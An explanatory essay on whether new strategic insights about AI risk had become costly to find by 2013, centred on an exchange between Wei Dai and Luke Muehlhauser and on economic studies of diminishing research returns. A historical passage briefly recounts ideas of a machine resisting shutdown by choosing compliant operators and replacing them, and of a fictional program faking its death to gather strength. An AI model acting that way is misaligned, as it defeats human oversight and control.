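# Are new strategic insights about AI risk costly to find, and did early researchers take the easy ones?

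## The 2013 claim that the easy insights had been found

A strategic insight about AI risk is a new consideration, about how artificial intelligence will develop or what people should do in response, that ought to change plans or priorities. Strategic research is the search for such insights. In September 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, wrote that a few people had found most of the easy insights over the previous 15 years. Muehlhauser added that new ones were costly to find and that most of the old ones had never been written up clearly. These comments appear in a thread under Wei Dai's *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012). Dai, a regular writer on the discussion site LessWrong, disputed both the claim and what followed from it. The disagreement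 matters for funding, because paying people to look for more insights is probably a poor use of money if the easy ones are gone, but could be one of the better uses available if they are not.

Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes existential risks as those of humans going extinct or losing their long-term potential. People who count AI among these risks fear that a system far more capable than humans might pursue goals that leave no room for humans. They worry more if AI ability rises fast. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described what he later named the intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine that can design a better machine, which then designs a still better one, and so on. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good thought this could end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to give the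 machines the aim of serving human beings. Early researchers used the name "Friendly AI" for a machine with humane values that stay stable while it improves itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea at nearly book length in the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

A crucial consideration is one that would overturn a plan if the planners took it into account. Dai suggested a possible example in the thread. Work on Friendly AI might attract clever people who then drift into building ordinary, dangerous AI, so that the work brings the danger closer and does more harm than good. A Friendly AI group that came to believe this would have reason to stop its programme rather than adjust it. The concept belongs to macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future, a field that Nick Bostrom pioneered, according to the EA Forum's *Macrostrategy*.

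The early researchers were a small circle around Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which took the name MIRI in 2013. Shulman worked there, mostly on strategy. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Several of the circle's ideas go back to the extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists that opened in 1991. Sandberg, who worked at FHI, recalls that in its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes wrote on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI was among the risks that worried FHI's researchers most, but it became a major focus of their academic work only around 2010. So only a handful of people worked on the subject during the 15 years that Muehlhauser had in mind, roughly 1998 to 2013, and not all of them did so full time.

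### MIRI's turn to mathematics in April 2013

Five months before the exchange, MIRI (2013) published its strategy for the year, in which it sorted its past research into three kinds. Both sides later used these categories in their arguments.

Expository research organises and explains strategic thinking that people could previously get only by talking to experts or digging through disorganised writing such as mailing-list archives. Strategic research aims to improve understanding of how technologies will evolve and which current interventions are most promising. Friendly AI research develops the theory of how to build a safe machine. Some of its problems were philosophical, such as how to extrapolate human values, and were so confused that nobody could yet state them clearly. Others were mathematical, such as the "Löbian obstacle", in which a theorem in logic makes it hard for a system that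 insists on proof before it acts to approve a successor that relies on the same kind of proof.

Expository research means writing up existing ideas, while strategic research means discovering new ones. The distinction is less clear in practice because, as MIRI noted, organising and explaining old work often takes a good deal of research effort.

MIRI decided to put most of its research money into mathematics. It cut expository work because it doubted that more of the kind it could easily buy was worth much, given that a survey article by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy and a book by Bostrom were on the way. It said that more strategic research would have high value if the quality was high. Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, and Yudkowsky had already spent most of January to March on it. But strategy would get a minority of the budget, for three reasons. First, good strategic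 research was "difficult to purchase", because very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability, and others could hardly catch up when most of the existing analysis had no clear write-up. Second, MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI theory, where Yudkowsky had done more technical work than anyone. Third, academics were more likely to take up mathematics. A strategic argument about AI depends on several assumptions that other academics may not share, whereas a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring whether it matters to the world. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each.

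In the April list, strategic research was hard to get done because few people could do it and the written record was poor, not because ideas were running out. In September, Muehlhauser added a different cause, that the easy part was over. The two causes call for different remedies. Clear books and articles should make the research easier if the problem is a poor record, because more people could then contribute, but if the easy insights are gone, better books will produce more well-informed people who find little.

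### The exchange of September 2013

Dai's post raised a doubt about MIRI's whole direction. Dai considered one possible answer to sceptics, that it was too early to judge and somebody should first investigate whether Friendly AI was feasible and safe. This made sense to Dai, except that the investigation could itself be dangerous. A team might overrate its abilities, or cling to a theory because it had already spent years on it. If the team decided to give up, some members might reject the decision, leave, and start their own AI project with what they had learned.

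Muehlhauser first replied that MIRI was years away from having a Friendly AI team, and that meanwhile it was useful to turn talented young people toward concrete problems. He expected strategic information to be one benefit of the mathematics. Dai asked why MIRI did not draw people into strategy directly, and what strategic information the workshops had produced so far. Muehlhauser protested that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy and that it had paid Shulman's salary for years. He said the workshops had produced "very little so far", but he hoped to learn how hard Friendly AI was, what kinds of researchers it needed, which parts outsiders could do, and which problems were dangerous enough to keep secret.

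Muehlhauser gave the same reason the following month to Holden Karnofsky and two other critics, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. He said some insights would come only from trying to build the systems. For example, he did not expect to learn "from a philosopher's chair" how many designs close to the Friendly ones are worse than an indifferent AI, or how much extra effort it takes to get past them.

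Dai concluded from "very little so far" that getting strategic information through mathematics was very costly, both in resources and in possible harm. Muehlhauser replied that Dai might be underestimating how costly new strategic insights were by any route, because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and company had "picked up most of the low-hanging fruit over the past 15 years". He added in brackets that most of it had no clear write-up anywhere. Muehlhauser hedged the claim about low-hanging fruit ("You might be", "I think") and made it to defend a budget. Mathematics looked like an expensive way to get strategic insights only if there was a cheaper way, and he doubted that there was.

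He gave two examples. He was not sure that Bostrom's forthcoming book, which had taken many person-years, held any strategic insight new to insiders. Two 2013 reports by Yudkowsky and Katja Grace on how fast AI might improve itself had also taken a lot of work, but he thought they only set up the problem and showed what a much larger effort would have to do.

These examples are weaker evidence than he took them to be. MIRI's own April document lists much of Bostrom's book under expository research, and years spent explaining known ideas don't show how hard it is to find new ones. The Yudkowsky report is better evidence, since MIRI had classed it as strategic research and, by Muehlhauser's account, months of work by a leading insider had produced no new insight. But it is only one case, and the report was laying foundations, a stage at which one would not expect new insights yet.

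Dai replied, "I find it relatively easy to write down my strategic thoughts". Dai's posts were well received on LessWrong, so they seemed to be a counterexample to the supposed difficulty. Dai acknowledged that insiders might have already thought of all these arguments and taken them into account, but asked why, in that case, nobody had written them down, since doing so was not hard.

Muehlhauser had the impression that Yudkowsky, Shulman, Bostrom and perhaps others had already considered most of the ideas in Dai's strategic posts, though he said those three could confirm or deny it. He added that nobody had written down a lot more of the ideas, and that his own attempts to get them written had gone slowly.

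Earlier in the comment that contains the claim, Muehlhauser says he had skimmed Dai's strategy-relevant posts, and he lists 18 of them, from *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* to *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). He based the claim on that skim and on a guess about what three other people had thought. None of the three confirms the guess in the thread.

Insiders may also have "considered" an idea without resolving it. In *Outside View(s)*, Dai argued that no team could reach the standard of proof that Shulman had said a good team would demand, because a Friendly AI would permanently lock in many philosophical assumptions and philosophers have fully solved almost none of their significant problems. Yudkowsky may well have thought about this before, but he and Dai still argued about it at length in the comments without settling it. A public write-up of such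 an idea might help insiders as well as everyone else.

However, Dai was unsure whether some of his own arguments were new, and readers will not be much better at telling. In the same discussion, Dai set out an argument that competition will favour people whose values are simple to pass on to machines, but said it might have come from Bostrom or someone else. In the thread with Muehlhauser, Dai argued that an almost-Friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one, and thought somebody had already made the point on LessWrong but could not remember who.

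The rest of the exchange shows that Dai and Muehlhauser were estimating the difficulty of different things. Dai cared about research that the public could read and criticise. Dai argued that people doing such research only had to go beyond what was already published, and that telling them they had to catch up with what Yudkowsky and Shulman knew privately discouraged them. Dai also thought the private knowledge was of little use even for guiding MIRI, since no outsider could check it. Muehlhauser answered that publishing finished but unpublished thinking was what MIRI called expository research, and that this too was very hard to buy. He conceded that he believed Dai could reinvent much of what the insiders knew, but he was unsure about almost everyone else.

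If Dai could reinvent those ideas in spare-time blog posts, then they were easy to find, which is what "low-hanging fruit" means. Dai's ease in writing was therefore no evidence of how hard it would be to find an idea that no insider had. But the concession also supports Dai's practical case. When insiders will not publish an idea and a capable outsider can rediscover it in an evening, rediscovery may be the easiest way for the public to get it. Another commenter said roughly this, arguing that even posts that recovered five per cent of what insiders knew would be worthwhile, because more people could then check the reasoning.

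### Three assertions that need separate evidence

Muehlhauser's remark contains three claims: that a few people made most of the discoveries, that further discoveries are expensive, and that most discoveries have not been written down. Any one of these could be true even if the other two are false.

Muehlhauser had himself collected some of the evidence against the historical claim that a few people made most of the discoveries. He introduces his timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which covers 1863 to 1993, by saying that many people developed the ideas bit by bit over decades, and denies that "a Few Great Men" came up with everything in one go. In 1966 the writer Cade argued that rivalry would drive nations to hand control to intelligent machines, and that the process would end with a single authority over the whole Earth. In 1970 Good explained that switching off the power might not work,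 because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose compliant ones and later replace them with robots. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program fakes its own death so that it can gather strength in secret and then turn on people. In 1982 Good raised the possibility of building the superintelligent machine first and asking it to solve the philosophical problems of ethics.

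All of these predate Muehlhauser's 15 years, and he says that new ideas came much faster after 1993, so the timeline does not refute him. But "picked up" could mean two things. The circle may have discovered the easy insights, or it may have collected, sharpened and connected insights that other people had already had. When a reader asked whether the history had been worth writing, Muehlhauser answered that he had seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, and had found none. This supports his claim, since the insiders seem to have already known whatever people had thought of by 1993. A run of important ideas from 1998 to 2013 that were first stated clearly by people outside the circle would count against it.

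Even if the history is right, it is weak evidence about what is left to find. With so few people working on the subject, a handful of names would dominate any list of discoveries, whether nearly all the insights had been found or hardly any. Conversely, if hundreds of people had made the discoveries over a century, they might still have found all the easy insights, leaving only hard ones.

If the 2013 claim is right, further insights should take a lot of work to find, so insights found quickly after 2013 would count against it. The best counterexample would be an idea that was new to the insiders, changed plans, and took someone only days or weeks to find using what people knew in 2013. One such case would not be enough, because the time spent on hundreds of quick posts that contained no insight is also part of the work, and nobody counts those posts. Long projects that found nothing are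 weak evidence for the claim, because the ideas may be hard to find or the wrong people may have been looking in the wrong place.

The claim that most discoveries are unwritten is the easiest of the three to disprove in a particular case, because one old document is enough. But Muehlhauser said that most had no *clear* write-up, and MIRI's definition of expository research allows for ideas that sit disorganised in mailing-list archives. Muehlhauser had himself collected and uploaded extropians posts from 1998 onward. An idea in a forgotten email from 1999 is therefore unwritten in his sense, but it can still be checked. An idea that existed only in conversation can't be, unless someone kept notes. How much a field writes down also doesn't determine how hard new insights are to find, since newcomers could find them every month in a field that keeps half its ideas in people's heads, and they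 could be very hard to find in one that publishes everything.

The more ideas were left unwritten, the harder it is for outsiders to test whether the insiders had most of them, since the evidence is the insiders' own memory. That memory tends to overstate what they knew, because it is easy to believe you had already thought of an argument that sounds obvious once someone has stated it.

### What to ask of each idea

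Dai and Muehlhauser had much the same facts and interpreted them differently, so general impressions will not settle the dispute. Examining particular ideas can help more, and five things are worth knowing about each one.

1. What is the earliest known statement? An argument counts for more than a plot in a novel, and a dated document counts for more than a recollection. A claim of private knowledge needs support from someone other than the person who makes it.

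2. What did the later version add? It may have supplied a mechanism, a definition, an estimate or an answer to an objection, or it may only have put an old point in better prose. Good prose can be worth paying for, but it is exposition.

3. How much effort did it take? The hours spent finding the idea are a separate quantity from the hours spent writing it up, and Muehlhauser's example of Bostrom's book shows how easily one passes for the other.

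4. Did it need evidence that was unavailable in 2013? If an idea depends on experiments with systems that did not yet exist, the early researchers could not have picked it, and its arrival does not show that they missed something easy. It may still show that new insights can become cheap again when the world supplies new facts.

5. Did it change anyone's decisions? A strategic insight ought to change plans, so an idea that moved nobody has a weaker title to the name, though the fault may lie with the audience. Dai's argument that Friendly AI research could hasten the danger was in front of MIRI in September 2013. In October, in Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky was still giving as the next step a write-up of open problems in Friendly AI, as quickly as possible.

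## Why each new insight might cost more than the last

Muehlhauser based his judgment of what new insights cost on a few projects he knew well. Economists have studied the same question across science and industry, with far more data. They and others have suggested several reasons why discoveries might get more expensive. More than one of these reasons could apply at once, but they imply different things about what a funder should pay for.

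### Easy ideas go first

The simplest reason is that people take the easiest ideas first. Scott Alexander's *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* compares scientists to foragers who have just set up camp. They gather all the food near the camp on the first day and have to go a little further each day after that, so they bring home less per hour even if they are as skilled and hard-working as ever.

Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, found that the ease of discovering mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets fell exponentially. The number of discoveries per year need not fall as well, because it also depends on how much effort people put in. However, mammal species and elements are fixed sets, and it is less clear that strategic ideas are.

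How steeply the cost of new insights rises depends on how unevenly their difficulty is spread. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of discovery by AI systems, describes this with a single number, α. The total cost of D discoveries grows like D to the power α, and the cost of the next one grows like D to the power α − 1. If α is 2, the hundredth discovery costs ten times as much as the tenth, and if α is 1.5, it costs about three times as much. *NOVA* gives rough values of 2 for elementary mathematics and 1.5 for competition mathematics, but only as illustrations, and any value for AI strategy would be a guess.

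### An invented example

*A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) compares discovery to collecting cards from random packets. The collector soon has the common cards and then gets mostly duplicates. The example below works the same way, using invented numbers.

Suppose a field contains 100 insights, of which 20 are easy and 80 are hard. In a year of work, a researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given easy insight and a 0.2% chance of finding any given hard one. At the start, a year's work yields 20 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.002 = 2.16 insights on average, so each takes about 0.5 researcher-years to find. After three people have worked for 15 years, or 45 researcher-years in total, the chance that they have all missed a given easy insight is 0.9 to the power 45, or just under 1%.

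| Researcher-years already spent | Easy ideas left | Hard ideas left | Expected cost of a new idea, in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 4.1 | 77.6 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 75.3 | 4.2 |
| 45 | 0.2 | 73.1 | 6.1 |
| 90 | 0.0 | 66.8 | 7.5 |

Nearly all of the increase in the research time needed per insight happens while the easy ideas are running out. After that, each insight takes a long time to find, but that time rises slowly, and at 45 researcher-years almost three quarters of the ideas are still undiscovered. So Muehlhauser could have been right that the easy ideas had gone, and a funder could still have been right to pay for more research, provided a new insight was worth six years of a researcher's salary.

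Now suppose a newcomer cannot see what the three have found. In a year the newcomer finds about 2.2 ideas, and the three already know about 92% of them. Dai could truthfully say that the newcomer finds ideas easily, and Muehlhauser could truthfully say that hardly any of them are new. If the three have published nothing, all 2.2 ideas are new to the public.

Events can also add to the stock of easy ideas. If a new kind of AI system makes five more available, the expected effort to find the next idea drops from about 6 researcher-years to about 1.5, and stays low until people have found those too.

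In this highly simplified example, all the ideas are equally valuable, all the researchers are equally good, and everyone recognises an insight when they find it.

### Newcomers have more to learn

New insights can become harder to find even if ideas aren't running out. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) cites Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants and adds that "one must first climb up their backs". As knowledge accumulates, newcomers need more training before they can contribute. They can study longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower subject, which makes them depend on colleagues.

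Jones tested this on American patents from 1975 to 1999, using a public records website to find the birth dates of about 56,000 inventors. Their average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, and teams grew in all 36 technological categories. Inventors also became more specialised. The website gave a unique match for only about a quarter of the inventors Jones looked up. Jones warns that these were not a random sample, though controlling for how they differed from the other inventors changed the age results little.

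Inventors in fields with a lot of prior knowledge are no older at their first patent than inventors elsewhere. Jones suggests this is because people choose their fields, and would avoid one that demanded many more years of study for the same income. These fields therefore end up with narrower specialists and larger teams.

Jones suggests that this burden may explain the "fishing out" of ideas in economists' models, or may add to it. In AI strategy, the stock of knowledge in 2013 was small, so learning it was hard mainly because it was poorly documented. Inventors cope with the burden by specializing narrowly and working in teams, but a field with a handful of people could hardly do the same.

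### Roughly logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series of essays for FHI, arrived at diminishing returns by asking what to expect when one knows almost nothing. The series begins with a single question of unknown difficulty, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor. Suppose that the answer will take at least x units of work and at most y, and that every order of magnitude in between is equally likely. The chance of having the answer after z units is then

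log(z/x) / log(y/x).

If a question could take anywhere from 1 to 1,000 researcher-years, and each doubling of effort adds the same chance of answering it, then the first 10 years give a one-in-three chance of success and the next 90 raise it to two in three. The chance that one more year will succeed is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the years already spent.

Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a field with many questions. If their difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and hard questions are not systematically worth more than easy ones, total benefits also grow with the logarithm of effort. In such a field, about as many questions take ten to a hundred years as take one to ten, but the harder batch takes ten times as much work to finish. The logarithmic rule holds fairly well even if researchers choose questions badly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's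 spreadsheet examples, there are 100 questions, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers who know nothing about them work on all of them at once. Between 200 and 1,000 units of work, the rate of return falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the rule predicts a fifth.

As evidence, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who claimed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources spent on them grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar one, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that the drug pattern may have other causes.

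The logarithmic rule fits AI strategy poorly in two respects. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next, and a crucial consideration may be such a discovery. The rule can also fail at the start of a field, when returns may be better than logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors in young fields grows with the square root of the total number of contributors. Between the first researcher-year and the forty-fifth, the effort needed for each new insight would rise 45-fold under a logarithmic rule, but less than sevenfold under a square-root rule.

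Many insights could still arrive even if each one takes a lot of work. A field that had used 45 researcher-years and then hired 300 people would double its total effort nearly three times in one year. That is about half as many doublings as it went through between its first researcher-year and its forty-fifth.

### The evidence from computer chips, and its critics

The best-known data come from Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, so if growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, productivity must have fallen. Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity fell by about 7% a year.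 They found the same pattern in farming, where yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009 while research effort grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the chip result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rises about 64,000-fold on the same data. Both assumptions fit the curve equally well. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues switched to counting years of life saved, reasoning that life expectancy normally rises in a straight line. They concede in the paper that their unit is "clearly just a convenient definition" and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential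 growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, also asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

This objection matters more for AI strategy than for economics. An economist may have good reason to care about percentage growth, but nobody measures strategic insight that way. The 18-fold figure is the increase in research effort needed to keep up an exponential trend. That effort could rise even if each idea took the same amount of work as before, or less. The figure therefore supports the 2013 claim only by a loose analogy.

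Counting ideas more directly gives a different picture. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen, while firms' growth after allowing for their patents had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which uses figures from an earlier version, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50% from 1977, although the data are too noisy to be sure that it rose at all. To check whether firms were simply patenting smaller ideas, Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and found that the number per dollar had tripled. A patent is still a poor stand-in for an insight that overturns a plan,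 but the result undercuts the view that ideas become harder to find everywhere.

Insights may also take more work to find as a field grows because the newcomers are less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that the share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already in research, the newcomers would lower the average. Using data on earnings, including those of people who moved into or out of research, they estimate that average ability among researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. The resulting decline in research productivity should end when the share of workers in research stops growing. They think that ideas are also getting harder to find. AI strategy began with a few unusually committed people, so the average insight could take more work as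 the field expands, even if plenty of easy ideas are left.

People may also get better at searching. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that better methods and larger inputs have generally more than made up for this over the long run. In the invented example, methods that doubled every researcher's chances of finding a new idea after year 15 would cut the work needed for each one from about six researcher-years to about three.

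### Why cheap ideas might remain

New evidence can make hard ideas easy. *Big and Small* (2010) reports Harwit's finding that most of the important discoveries in astronomy came from new technology and peaked soon after it appeared, usually within five years. People trained outside astronomy were more likely than astronomers to find new phenomena. If an astronomer had complained that the easy discoveries were gone just before a new kind of telescope arrived, the complaint would have been true only until astronomers began using it. AI strategy in 2013 was in a similar position if its easy ideas depended on what AI systems turned out to be like.

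Easy insights may also have been available all along but missed, because there are too many possible ideas for anyone to search. A commenter on a post by Dai argued in 2025 that this can make easy ideas harder to find than difficult ones. On this view, people at any given state of knowledge could take far more next steps than there are specialists to try them. Most of those steps are difficult, and nobody knows in advance which are simple and useful, so specialists choose a rough direction and try things more or less at random. They can build long chains of difficult reasoning, such as the fastest known methods for factoring large numbers, and still miss a simple point that anyone could have made.

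Suppose instead that the field contains 2,000 simple ideas and a researcher has one chance in 1,000 of finding any particular one in a year. The first ideas take about 0.5 researcher-years each to find, as before. But after 45 researcher-years, more than 1,900 ideas are left, and finding the next one still takes only about 0.52 researcher-years. To researchers in the field, the early years would look much the same in both versions.

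The argument depends on two meanings of "easy". An idea may be easy to work out once somebody thinks of it, or it may be likely to occur to somebody. The 80 hard ideas in the first version could all be simple points that few people would think of. Each would take an evening to write up and look obvious afterwards, but a new one would still take six researcher-years on average, nearly all of it spent on attempts that produced nothing.

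Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, is a favourite example of a simple idea that came late. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out a severe limit of the simplest networks, and researchers took years to get past it with this method. Yudkowsky once wrote that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed that the step took between five minutes and three days. The example is less clear-cut than he thought, because the modern method dates from 1970 and somebody applied it to neural networks in 1982. Much of the delay was therefore in carrying a known idea from one field to another. This kind of insight is still easy, but specialists in a single field are likely to miss it.

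Finally, people may leave ideas unexplored because of who already works on the subject. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compared their roughly 3,000 narrow subfields with about 31,000 similar ones where the eminent scientist had not died. After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everybody else published 8.6% more. Within five years the increase fully offset the decline.

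The extra papers were better than average. After the star's death, people who had never worked with the star published nearly 40% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%, but no more little-cited papers. Most of these authors were outsiders rather than the star's old rivals. They drew on different literature, but they worked on the subfield's central topics and did not generally overturn its results. The stars had not blocked them in any obvious way. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. The increase was largest where the star had been most distinguished, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had not wanted to challenge a leading figure. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the increase, because it comes from comparing subfields that may also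 differ in other ways.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and AI strategy was not a large, well-funded science. But their study shows that good contributions can be possible even when few people attempt them. Dai complained that outsiders were discouraged when told to catch up with what Yudkowsky and Shulman knew privately. That deterrent is similar and perhaps stronger, since a biologist can at least read what the star has published.

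### What is different about strategy

All the models above assume that researchers can tell when they have found something. A chip designer can count transistors and a mathematician can check a proof, but strategic work on AI risk has almost no such feedback. The disaster would happen at most once, after people had already acted on the advice. If it never happens, nobody can easily tell whether a plan prevented it or was unnecessary. Cotton-Barratt's formula for revising the odds after a failed attempt applies only where people would have recognised a success. In strategy, somebody may state an important consideration, get no response and drop it, so that others have to find it again.

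The lack of an agreed test for ideas makes new insights harder to find, because people keep arguing about old ideas instead of building on them. Dai and Yudkowsky, for example, have not settled their argument over whether a Friendly AI team could ever be sure enough of its design. But the lack of a test may also leave some easy insights unfound. Some of the accepted assumptions that nobody can test are probably wrong, and one person might notice an error in an afternoon.

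Strategic questions are also hard to divide among many people. Thousands of engineers can each improve one part of a chip or its manufacturing process, but the parts of a strategic question often have to be considered together. For example, whether anyone should work on Friendly AI depends on how fast AI will advance, what competitors will do and how hard the technical problem is, and a new answer on any of these can reverse the conclusion drawn from the others. Cotton-Barratt notes that even when a question does break into parts, one part may contain essentially all of the difficulty, so solving the rest helps very little. Hiring ten times as many strategists may therefore produce far fewer than ten times as many insights.

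### Telling the explanations apart

Overlap between people's ideas is probably the most informative thing to measure. If the easy ideas are gone, people who search independently should keep finding what others already know, as in the first version of the invented example, where the overlap is 92%. This should rarely happen if the space of ideas is huge, and in the version with 2,000 ideas the overlap is about 4%. Muehlhauser's impression of Dai's posts implies high overlap, but documents by people who had not read each other would be much better evidence. Even then, some overlap would come from a shared background, since people who grew up on the same novels and mailing lists tend to think of the same things.

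Timing helps show whether new evidence led to insights, because those insights should cluster soon after surprising developments in AI. Late insights that needed no new facts would instead suggest that simple ideas had been overlooked.

If newcomers still found little once good introductions existed, that would be evidence against the burden of knowledge as the main obstacle, though the lack of feedback could also be holding them back. If leading figures deter others from contributing, the mix of contributors should change after one of them retires or changes subject.

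Researchers could distinguish a shortage of ideas from a fall in average ability by following the same strategists over time. If experienced strategists find fewer new ideas per year than they used to, ideas may be running out, although age or heavier workloads could also explain the drop. If their output stays steady while the field's average falls, the newcomers explain the change.

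## Arguments known for years but never written down

Muehlhauser's most direct evidence that the early researchers were ahead of everyone else came from MIRI's meetings. In the comments on *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, he told Dai that whenever the staff discussed strategy, they soon came to arguments that people like Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more. As far as he knew, nobody had written these down. He gave no examples. He had joined MIRI in April 2011, less than two and a half years earlier, so he had presumably learned the age of the arguments from Yudkowsky and Shulman themselves. But he knew first-hand how hard it was to get the arguments into writing.

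### Attempts to get them written

In 2012 Muehlhauser's *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* proposed an encyclopedia of open-access articles, written only by selected authors and about as difficult as those in *Scientific American*. Dai suggested improving LessWrong's existing wiki instead, and also asked the institute's staff to write down any unpublished ideas they had. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* reports that the institute created or greatly expanded a set of articles on that wiki. Dai heard that Shulman was writing up some of the unpublished ideas on his new blog.

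*Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists 18 posts on that blog for 2012 and 2013. They cover subjects including discounting, nuclear winter, immigration, farm animals and charity, and none has AI in its title. Shulman was willing to publish on AI strategy, and had written several short papers on it in 2009 and 2010, including one on arms control and the intelligence explosion. But he apparently kept "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts". Outsiders cannot tell how many of these were about AI. He used the folder for citations and links as well as ideas, so some drafts may have contained very little.

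Muehlhauser said that paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster. MIRI had tried paying people to talk to them and write up notes, but this mostly failed unless Muehlhauser did the writing, and he had an organisation to run. He thought only a few people, such as Nick Beckstead at FHI, could interview either man for an hour and produce something good from their notes, and they were already busy with other valuable work.

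He gave Dai several reasons for the delay: there was a lot to write up, other projects often seemed more valuable, and people sometimes hesitated to publish half-baked reasoning under their own names. One of those other projects was Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter story. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI, they mentioned the story most often, so finishing it might have been a better use of a summer than explaining strategy.

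Secrecy was another reason some arguments went unwritten. A commenter on *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* said Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building very capable AI. His reluctance mainly concerned technical work, but Muehlhauser had similar doubts about at least one strategic question. He thought it might be unwise to discuss publicly in detail how much an attempt at Friendly AI raises the chance of something worse than an indifferent AI.

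Near the end of the exchange, he proposed lowering the standard from careful articles to quick sketches, which take much less work and are often enough to start a useful debate. He promised to post a sketch within days on whether making humans more intelligent would help with Friendly AI, and a post on that subject appeared before the end of the year. But he was more eager to publish than anyone else at MIRI, and he most wanted to see other people's arguments published.

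### What MIRI concluded at the end of the year

In April 2013 MIRI decided to spend little on exposition. When Muehlhauser reviewed the year's research for MIRI, he concluded that exposition tended to be worth more per unit of effort than new strategic research. MIRI and FHI had "an uncommonly large backlog" of finished strategic work that they had never clearly explained, and explaining it would take less effort than doing original research and then explaining that too.

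This reasoning is based only on the effort required. A new insight that overturned a plan could be worth far more than a clear account of an old insight, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that MIRI had no quantitative measure of what its research achieved.

The review also reports that staff had spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book, and more than 15 commenting on a book by the economist Robin Hanson about running copies of human brains as software. Some of MIRI's private thinking may therefore have reached the public through other people's books, where readers could not easily tell whose it was. The review lists 5 to 25 hours for a typical short analysis for MIRI's own blog, and 10 to 60 for a typical in-depth one.

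If a short post takes 25 hours, one person working 2,000 hours a year could write 80. Writing time therefore does not explain why arguments stayed unwritten for five years. They probably stayed unwritten because very few people knew them, and those few kept choosing to do something else.

Muehlhauser also repeated his view that the easy insights had already been found, this time crediting "humanity" rather than Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others. He warned that a "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important strategic variable might take ten PhD theses' worth of work. Such an update would double the odds of something, for example raising its probability from 50% to 67%. At four years per thesis, that would be 40 researcher-years.

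His figure was a guess, and it concerned evidence on questions such as when very capable AI will arrive or how fast it will improve. A new argument can change a plan without any new data, so finding one could take far fewer resources.

### Private drafts after 2013

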